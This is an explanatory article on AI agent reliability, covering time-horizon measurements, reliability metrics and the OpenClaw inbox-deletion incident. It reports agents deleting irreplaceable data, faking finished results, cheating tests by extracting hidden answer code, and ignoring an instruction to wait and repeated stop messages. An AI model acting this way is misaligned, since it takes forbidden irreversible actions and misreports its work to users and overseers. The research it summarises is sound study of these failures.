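Failures like these are hard for a user to spot. Rahman and colleagues found that in 84.1% of failed coding and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own. Some successful runs also did damage. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It finished the project, so the benchmark scored the run as solved, and the p^n formula would also count it as a success. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions across the runs, 75% of them irreversible.

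The recovery rate is only a rough guide. Rahman and colleagues call it directional because it rests on a smaller sample than their classification of mistakes. In about 43% of the failed runs, the failure also built up gradually with no single turning point, so the calculation, which assumes one mistake and one chance of rescue, does not describe them.

### METR's time horizon

Step counts are hard to compare between agents, because one may need thirty clicks for something another does in a single tool call. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

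METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve of the agent's success against human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours.

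Horizons have grown quickly. METR put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January, Cotra had expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026.

That forecast was too low. On November 20 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January METR (2026) had estimated the doubling time for models released since 2023 at about 131 days, or a little over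 four months.

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any single horizon. METR had few long tasks when it tested Opus 4.6, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this in several ways in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

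Agents can also pass a test without doing the work. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how evaluators treated its attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they are a poor guide to jobs that lack these features. The November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and none met its standard for an employee.

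Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Errands differ from software tasks at least as much as research does, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work.

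### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

A success rate of 50% is far too low for most errands. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with task length measured by the time a human would need. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its half-life is its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 10-hour half-life would complete half of 10-hour tasks and a quarter of 20-hour tasks. This is the p^n model with p as the chance of getting through each minute without failing and n as the number of minutes.

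Under this model, the horizon for a success rate q is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(q)/ln(0.5). For 99%, the multiplier is 0.0145, so a 10-hour horizon at 50% implies about 9 minutes at 99%, and a 40-hour horizon implies about 35 minutes. When Ord wrote, horizons were doubling every seven months. At that rate, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. At one doubling every four months, the lag would be about two years.

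Ord's model is simpler than METR's own curve and fit METR's first results about as well. But it predicts that an 80% horizon is about a third as long as a 50% horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and they found 80% horizons a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons.

The results for people fit a constant failure rate even less well. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which would imply about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but noted that combining results from people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

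In February 2026 Ord dropped the assumption that an agent's failure rate is constant and concluded that it probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes this revision and an analysis by Fergus Hamilton, who used a formula with an extra number called the shape. The failure rate is constant when the shape is 1 and falls during the task when the shape is lower. Hamilton estimated a shape of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The table applies a shape of 0.75, the middle of the range for models, to an agent with a 10-hour horizon at 50%.

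| Success rate | Task length, constant failure rate | Task length, falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 hours | 25 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 2 hours 12 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 49 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |

If an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on, more of the risk comes at the beginning. Compare it with an agent that has a constant failure rate and the same 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The agent with the falling rate is more likely to complete tasks longer than that horizon but less likely to complete shorter ones, so the tasks it can complete 99% of the time are even shorter.

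Zhao argued in November that curves like METR's can't show whether the failure rate falls at all, because they may reflect only that some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and the agent gets through each hour of an easy task 90% of the time and each hour of a hard one 10% of the time. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks. Of two-hour tasks, it completes 81% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall, while a one-hour half-life predicts 25%. The failure rate appears to drop in the second hour even though it is constant within each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

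Running the same tasks repeatedly can help distinguish these explanations. If the failure rate within a task is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing one two-hour task of the same kind. If the rate falls, the two short runs are harder, because the agent faces the risky beginning twice. If the rate rises, perhaps because mistakes accumulate, the two short runs are easier.

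When Zhao applied this test to METR's public data, no model showed a clearly falling failure rate. The rate seemed to rise for the five leading models in the older data set and for nine of ten leading models in the newer one. But in the newer set, none showed this rise when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had timed. The test also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a longer stretch of a short one, which the data can't confirm.

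The direction of the change is therefore unsettled, and any 99% horizon calculated from a 50% horizon is a guess. Chen and colleagues say it is an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

The time a task takes a person may be an especially poor measure of its difficulty for AI when the task is short. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed as human time rose from 2 to 30 minutes. Many errands would take a person about that long, so their length may be little help in predicting whether an agent will complete them.

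The kind of task may matter more than its length. According to METR, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If success rates followed a pure half-life, tasks of equal length would have about the same odds of success. The uneven pattern is better for users, because they could hand over the tasks that always work and keep the others. But they would have to know which tasks always work, and a single successful run doesn't establish that.

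### Why coding agents matured first

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and noticed that agents had trouble in environments without clear feedback. Rahman and colleagues' comparison of coding with terminal work is consistent with this. Coding agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, yet went on to solve the task 72% of the time. Terminal agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time.

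Coding agents could run tests, which revealed mistakes the model had missed and confirmed when a repair had worked. Terminal error messages presumably also helped agents notice mistakes, but the absence of an error message doesn't prove that a repair has worked. In the 50-step example, a 72% recovery rate would raise success to 0.89, but a 19% rate would raise it only to 0.68. The overall figure of 0.73 is closer to the lower figure because almost three-quarters of the runs were terminal runs.

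The tasks and the mix of agents also differed, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. Still, Rahman and colleagues found the same general pattern of failure with all four harnesses they examined, and the failures varied more by task than by harness.

Most errands have no equivalent of a test to show whether they were done correctly. If an assistant books the dentist for the wrong Wednesday, the practice confirms the appointment as usual. The user may discover the mistake only on arriving, long after the assistant has finished the task. Checking for a confirmation would catch a booking that never went through, but not one made for the wrong day.

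Tests also make agents easier to train. Newsroom America's summary of the METR update credits much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. A program can score a coding attempt within minutes by running the tests. Booking dental appointments is harder to train for, because a dental practice would not accept thousands of trial bookings and someone would have to judge whether each appointment suited the patient. Developers can train agents on imitation websites, but those include only the complications that someone thought to add.

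An assistant's mistakes often reach other people immediately, whereas programmers can usually discard a bad change before anyone uses the software. Wang and colleagues point out that restoring an agent to an earlier state does not undo what it has already done elsewhere, and that the restored agent may repeat an action, such as a payment.

In Rahman and colleagues' runs, agents also sometimes faked success by inventing a result or simulating a finished task. This happened most often in open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic check. The same problem can arise with errands, because the user may have no evidence of a booking except the assistant's report.

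### Scout, a program for finding mistakes

A second model might catch mistakes that the environment doesn't reveal, and several assistants already use one to check actions. But general-purpose models are poor at finding where a long run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues tested six such models on runs that people had labeled. The best score for identifying the exact first mistake was 26.8% on failed coding runs and 32.3% on failed terminal runs. But the models were often close. GPT-5.5's score on coding rose from 21.9% to 48.7% when the researchers accepted answers within three steps of the right one.

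Recognizing that a run had failed was easier than finding the mistake, but the models erred in opposite directions. About two in five of the coding runs that GPT-5.5 flagged as failures were correct, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed roughly two-thirds of the failures. An assistant with a checker like GPT-5.5 would often raise false alarms, while one with a checker like Claude Opus 4.6 would miss most mistakes.

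Rahman and colleagues then trained their own checker, Scout, on 1,904 labeled coding and terminal runs. Scout has 4 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. They first trained it to imitate written analyses that judged every step correctly, then had it write its own analyses and rewarded it for matching the human labels.

Because most steps are correct, a model can seem accurate by approving everything. For failed runs, the researchers therefore rewarded Scout based on the share of correct steps it approved multiplied by the share of mistakes it caught. Approving everything or rejecting everything then scores zero on the steps.

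Scout located mistakes better than the much larger models did. To test whether this ability would help agents complete more tasks, the researchers had Scout choose among several finished attempts at the same task.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | One attempt | Attempt chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Terminal tasks | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench | Software repairs | 75.6% | 78.0% |
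| BixBench | Biological data analysis | 50.1% | 53.2% |

On Terminal-Bench, using Scout to choose among several attempts cut the failure rate almost in half. The gains elsewhere were small, probably because most of Scout's training runs came from terminal work. Scout had not trained on biological data, so the improvement on biological tasks suggests that some of its skill carries over to new kinds of task. Part of the gain comes from having several attempts to choose from. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose instead, success on Terminal-Bench was 84.3%.

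An assistant could use this method for work it hasn't yet sent to anyone, such as an itinerary or a draft email. But it can't book five dentist appointments and keep the best one. For bookings and payments, a verifier would have to catch the mistake during the run, before the agent commits the user to anything. Rahman and colleagues propose using verifiers this way, but in their experiments with agents, Scout chose only among finished runs.

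## The same task five times: measuring reliability

Scout could improve results only because agents often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on another. This means a request that worked for a user last month may fail today.

To measure the variation, researchers run each task several times and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

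Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass^k and pass@k from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs. There are 252 ways to pick five of the 10 runs, and 126 of them contain only successes, so the formula in *WRIT* (2026) gives a pass^5 of 0.5. Computing 0.9^5 instead gives 0.59. This method overestimates pass^5 on average because it treats an uncertain 90% as exact. For pass@k, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) counts the groups of k runs that contain only failures and subtracts their share from 1.

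An agent can pass far more tasks at least once than it passes every time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using a Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them (28%) at least once but only 12 (14%) every time, and its average over all attempts was 19%. A leaderboard that runs each task once would report a score near 19%, which wouldn't show that the agent passed 12 of those 24 tasks only some of the time.

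### Two agents with the same average

The two assistants each moved 90 of 100 dentist appointments, but only one failed predictably. Running each task several times can measure that difference. Suppose an erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while a steady agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth.

| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
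| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in five attempts (pass@5) | 0.99999 | 0.90 |
| Five successes in five attempts (pass^5) | 0.59 | 0.90 |

A user can learn to trust the steady agent. Suppose ten errands come up every week. In the first week the steady agent fails at one, the user takes that errand back, and nothing goes wrong after that. The erratic agent fails at about one errand a week, or 52 a year, and the errand it fails at varies. Even after five successful grocery orders in a row, the next still has a one-in-ten chance of failing.

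The erratic agent is better only when the user can see a failure and try again without losing anything. Two attempts at an email would produce at least one good draft 99% of the time, whereas if the steady agent's first draft was bad, its retries would be bad in the same way.

Real errands rarely repeat exactly, so the steady agent's record helps with a new errand only if the user can tell whether that errand resembles the ones the agent failed to complete.

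### How the Princeton team tested 15 models

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University made the most thorough attempt to measure all this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They borrowed their framework from aviation, nuclear power and other fields that have never certified a system on its average success rate alone.

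The Princeton team used two benchmarks. One, GAIA, consists of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and each answer has to match a reference exactly. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2024) reported that people got 92% right and GPT-4 with plugins 15%. The team used 165 of the questions.

The other benchmark, τ-bench, is closer to an errand. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight or get a refund, and the agent has to help without breaking the company's rules. The agent passes if the database ends up in the correct state. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced both the benchmark and pass^k in *τ-bench*. Other researchers later found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the 26 verified ones.

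Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team set the models' randomness setting to zero where the provider allowed it, so much of the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. In further runs, the team tested the agents with reworded requests, with changed data formats, and with faults injected into 20% of tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings and judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

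From these runs the team calculated twelve measures in four groups, which they call consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

### Consistency

For each task, the team takes the share of successful runs, p, and calculates (2p − 1)^2. Outcome consistency is the average of these scores. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the agent got the same result every time. With only five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would still average 0.2.

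An earlier version of the formula scored any task with mixed results as zero. Four outside readers spotted the mistake, according to the study's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The range of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's post about the first draft, is therefore out of date.

According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, outcome consistency runs from 0.58 to 0.84 with the corrected formula. Each task with mixed results loses between 0.64 and 0.96 points, so an agent that scores 0.84 had mixed results on between a sixth and a quarter of the questions, and one that scores 0.58 had them on about half. The score does not measure capability, and the most accurate agent (79.2%) and the least accurate (12.9%) both got 0.84.

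The team also compared the agents' actions across runs and found that agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The order can matter even when the result is usually right. For example, an assistant that cancels the old dentist appointment before booking the new one, instead of after, may leave the user with no appointment if the booking fails.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways and so varies more between runs.

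### Faults and rewordings

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 with injected faults such as timeouts and server errors. Scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00 when requests were reworded to imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals, as in "latest census pls".

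The evidence that agents can survive server failures, even though they can stumble over typos, is weaker than it looks. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, before it passes an error to the agent. If the experiments worked that way, only about one fault in ten (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) reached the agent, so it received an error on roughly 2% of its calls.

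Other tests have found more trouble with tools. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5 made ten attempts at one task with several kinds of fault. Six runs were perfect, three scored 0.81, and one scored zero. A user who got the zero-scoring run would have ended up with nothing, even though the average was a respectable 0.84.

The rewordings may not be a clean test either, because they could add or remove information. One published example turns a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower into a question about Paris, which gives away part of the answer. On τ-bench, most recent models lost little accuracy when requests were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas a small misreading on GAIA can lead an agent to an entirely different web search.

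### Confidence

If an agent knew when it was likely to be wrong, a user could check only those cases. Two different abilities are involved here.

Calibration is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. The team groups runs by stated confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtracts the weighted average gap from 1. An agent that reports 80% confidence after each of ten errands and completes eight is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the user find the two that failed.

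Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that reports 95% confidence after each of its eight successes and 30% after each of its two failures has perfect discrimination, and the user has to check only the two low-confidence errands.

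Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but some of this improvement may just reflect higher accuracy. An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a calibration score equal to its success rate, so its score rises as it gets better at the tasks, even if it gets no better at predicting when it will fail. On τ-bench, all the agents were badly overconfident.

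Discrimination can't improve in this way, and its results have been worse. On τ-bench it has risen in newer models, but it started so low that most agents' confidence ratings were still useless for picking out failures. On GAIA it started higher but has stagnated, and in some of the latest models it has declined. The most accurate agent on GAIA had a discrimination score of only 0.57.

The agents rated their own work. Better methods exist, such as training a separate model to predict failure, but Rabanser and colleagues chose self-ratings because some of the alternatives need internal data that ordinary users of commercial models can't access. An assistant's developer can access that data, so a product might do better than these results suggest.

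### Broken rules

In the study, "safety" covers only how often an agent breaks a rule while doing a legitimate task and how much harm that could do. The score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1.

Suppose one agent makes a small billing error in 4% of its tasks, and another deletes a customer's booking in 1%. Both get a safety score of 0.99. Most people would much prefer the billing errors, so the score is informative only alongside the frequency and severity of the errors. For a similar reason, the team left safety out of its overall reliability score, because good results on other measures could hide a rare disaster.

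Recent models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. That is a problem for assistants that shop and book travel, and a user may not notice a wrong amount until the card statement arrives, if at all.

### How much reliability has improved

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues found that it improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy climbed steadily. The reliability gains on τ-bench were moderate. On GAIA there were hardly any, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

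The way the score is built explains some of this. On the Princeton University dashboard, robustness was already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. Predictability varies much more, from 0.43 to 0.84, but it depends partly on accuracy, for the same reason that calibration does. Consistency is probably the component least affected by these problems. It ranges from 0.69 to 0.84, shows no strong connection with accuracy, and supports the researchers' conclusion better than the overall score does.

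In their post on the first draft, they also acknowledged that although reliability was improving more slowly than accuracy, it wasn't necessarily improving slowly. A straight line through their results at the time would have reached perfect reliability in three years. They doubted that progress would be linear, because they expected going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

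A single reliability score may not be useful. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts many of the Princeton measures but keeps them separate, and proposes that firms set a minimum for each before testing begins. An agent that issues wrong refunds then can't pass just because it handles timeouts well.

### Objections to the study

Two benchmarks are a small sample of what people ask assistants to do. With only 26 airline tasks, one task more or less changes an agent's τ-bench score by almost four percentage points. The team also used only one harness for each benchmark. They acknowledge both limitations and plan to test widely used harnesses such as Claude Code.

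While preparing the final version, the team found many cases in which an agent working on GAIA had gone straight to a website that hosted the answers. They blocked the common sites and removed the answers from a file that the agents could have opened.

Using GPT-4o as a judge is harder to defend. It is older than most of the models it judged, and it may have missed violations or flagged some that didn't occur. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces "its own reliability concerns" and want to have people validate the safety measures. Until then, the general decline in violations is more believable than any exact rate.

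Users may also see more variation than the researchers did, because setting the randomness to zero removed a major source of it. The researchers say their results might overestimate the reliability of agents run at higher settings.

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how manageable their failures are, which is a reason to study reliability separately from capability. A more basic objection to doing so is that reliability will follow from capability, because an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only for agents that never fail, and that current models are far from that point.

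The objection gains force well before accuracy reaches 100%. At an average success rate of 90%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.90, depending on how the failures are distributed among tasks. At 99%, the range is only 0.95 to 0.99, so consistency makes much less difference. But accuracy doesn't measure how bad the remaining failures are. Someone who delegates 2,000 errands a year to a 99% accurate assistant will have about 20 failures, and deleted files are much worse than late reminders. For high-stakes work without supervision, the researchers think reliability would stop being an issue only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

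### Newer models

In late November 2026 the Princeton dashboard still listed the same 15 agents. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it did not include GPT-6 Astra, the model Dots used at launch.

The best evidence on newer models comes from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and several universities. Its benchmark has 507 tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, refunding an order or updating an insurance claim. A simulated customer reveals some details only if the agent asks. The agent passes if it makes every required change to the records and no others. Each model attempted each task 20 times.

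| Model | Average success | Success in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ in the same way as the steady and erratic agents. Their averages are almost the same, but Astra reliably completes nearly three times as many tasks. Qwen3.8-27B is even more erratic: it completed 89% of the tasks at least once but 11% every time. Differences this large make it hard to believe that reliability simply follows from capability.

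They also suggest that the plateau in the Princeton results may be ending. Li and colleagues published a standard error for each model's average, which is larger when the model does very well on some tasks and very badly on others. Estimating outcome consistency from these figures with the Princeton formula gives about 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.62 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released two months earlier. The estimates are rough, and they aren't comparable with the Princeton scores, which come from other tasks and fewer runs. Astra's average was also slightly lower than Sol's, so some of its consistency comes from failing at the same tasks every time, though that is still an improvement for a user who is learning what to delegate.

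Astra is more consistent at some tasks than others. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analytical work in which they must decide whether to proceed, change course or stop. When the right decision was to stop, Astra's pass^3 and pass@3 were identical, so it got each task right on all three attempts or on none. When the right decision was to change course, 11 of the 13 agents never got a task right on all three attempts.

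Li and colleagues also found that in 97% of GPT-6 Astra's failures, the main sign of trouble was that the agent hadn't recovered from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. Sometimes agents carried on as if a failed action had worked. This is another reason to doubt that agents can reliably handle faults, although an unsuccessful search is a different problem from the server failures in the Princeton tests.

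### Assisting and acting alone

How much reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person reviews its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues credit this review for the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their frequent mistakes. When an agent acts alone, no one can catch a mistake before it takes effect, as when Operator bought the eggs. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful when a person reviews its work but unacceptable when it acts alone.

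Personal assistants both assist the user and act alone, often in the same errand. When one proposes three times for a dentist appointment, it is assisting, and an erratic agent is good enough because the user can reject a bad suggestion and ask for another. When it accepts the practice's offer and the $40 fee, it is acting alone unless the harness stops it for approval. The relevant measure therefore changes partway through the errand, from something like pass@k to pass^k, and a model may be good enough to plan the errand but not to finish it.

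Human review is a safeguard only if people catch the agent's mistakes. The researchers point out that hardly anyone has measured how well people and agents work together on tasks with many steps. Without review, even Claude Opus 5 would be dependable on fewer than half the tasks in Li and colleagues' benchmark.

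## OpenClaw: lost instructions and hostile messages

OpenClaw gave many people their first agent with broad access to personal accounts, months before the large companies released their assistants. Peter Steinberger, a programmer in Austria, started it in November 2025 as a weekend project called WhatsApp Relay. It runs on the owner's computer, works with models from many companies, and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram.

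At the end of January, OpenClaw reported 2 million visitors in one week and more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where programmers use stars to bookmark projects. Willison (2026) reported 196,000 stars by February 15. The project was on its third name by then, because Anthropic's lawyers had objected to "Clawd".

Much of OpenClaw's appeal came from its access to whatever its owner connected. Fortune (2026) described it as "always on", managing email and operating a browser. Krebs on Security (2026) quoted a security firm's list of testimonials, which included developers building websites from their phones while putting babies to sleep.

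Steinberger joined OpenAI in February. Sam Altman said that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and that OpenAI would continue to support it (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger, who blogs as steipete, wanted to build an agent that "even my mum can use", which he said would need much more thought about safety. The foundation opened in July as an American nonprofit. Siegler reports some skepticism about how independent the project can be, because Steinberger still makes the main decisions and OpenAI is a major donor. The foundation also announced that 4.5 million new "claws", or installed agents, were appearing every week, but this figure doesn't show how many people kept using them.

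Version 2.0 followed at the end of August with simpler installation and a rebuilt browser app. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that some users lost their automations in the upgrade. It also notes that OpenClaw leaves more of the security configuration to its users than hosted assistants do.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw to sort old email. According to Yue's posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue told the agent to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and then "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting email without waiting for approval.

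Yue's screenshot shows the agent running one command after another. A comment in one command describes a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a keep list. Yue asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The messages didn't stop the agent, so Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed its processes.

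The agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to its own apology, quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so the loss may not have been permanent.

Yue blamed compaction, the summarizing of older conversation when the context window is nearly full. According to Yue, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. This explanation is plausible because the documentation OpenClaw (2026) published before the incident describes automatic compaction as on by default.

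Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply is weak evidence against Yue's explanation, because the question had just restated the rule and the model could have given the same answer whether or not the summary contained it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes the agent as ignoring the rule, but if Yue is right, the model no longer had the rule in its context.

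Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence after weeks of good results on a test inbox. The test inbox was too small to reveal the problem. Suppose each email takes up 500 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and compaction starts at 100,000 tokens. An inbox of 50 emails uses a quarter of that, so the agent could sort it every day without losing an instruction. In an inbox of 1,000 emails, compaction would start after about 200.

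The stop messages failed for a different reason. Readers told Yue that OpenClaw had a built-in command for a plain "stop", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The harness compared each whole message with a short list of phrases, and none of Yue's messages matched. A version numbered for February 24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list, according to release notes from OpenClaw (2026). The harness still required the whole message to match, because otherwise "add a stop at the pharmacy" would shut the agent down. But people in a hurry don't stick to a list of phrases, and a stop button would let them stop the agent without typing one.

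### How a summary loses a restriction

A compaction summary is supposed to let the agent carry on working, so it records the goal, the progress so far and the next steps. It can look complete without the rule "Don't delete anything until I approve", which is none of these. The goal of tidying the inbox makes sense without the rule, and as long as the agent has followed it, there is no reason to mention it in a summary of the recent conversation.

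In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created Yue's task with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent had tools to list, read and delete emails, and was instructed not to act until told to. After the harness compacted the conversation at 100,000 tokens, the simulated user sent a message, such as "continue", that did not authorize any deletion.

Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30. Only 25 of the 100 summaries included the rule. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that had lost the rule (37%) and 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). The sessions combined 20 random starting points with five follow-up messages, so they are not fully independent, but the difference is large.

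The same study placed 15 different restrictions in long conversations and checked which ones remained in the summaries. On average, the summaries kept 17%. In one set of conversations, they kept about 90% of the restrictions when the conversation was 10,000 tokens long, but that share fell as conversations grew to 100,000 tokens, while the summaries stayed about the same length. The share kept by GPT-5.4-mini ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting. Restrictions that people had written in real software projects survived only slightly more often than average, and no summarizer kept more than 28.6% of them.

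Summaries rarely turn a restriction into its opposite. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to compare 269 rules from coding sessions with the summaries that followed, and the model classified only three of the rules as contradicted.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether the missing rule causes the violations. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, continued with enough ordinary work to trigger compaction, and ended with a request that would break the rule. When the seven models could see the whole conversation, none ever carried out the request. After one compaction, they did so in 30% of sessions.

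Chen then edited the summaries. The model GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of sessions when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put it back into the same summary. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from summaries by a DeepSeek model, so an agent that seems obedient may simply have a good summarizer. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found violations in 87% of runs when compaction left out the restrictions and in none when it kept them.

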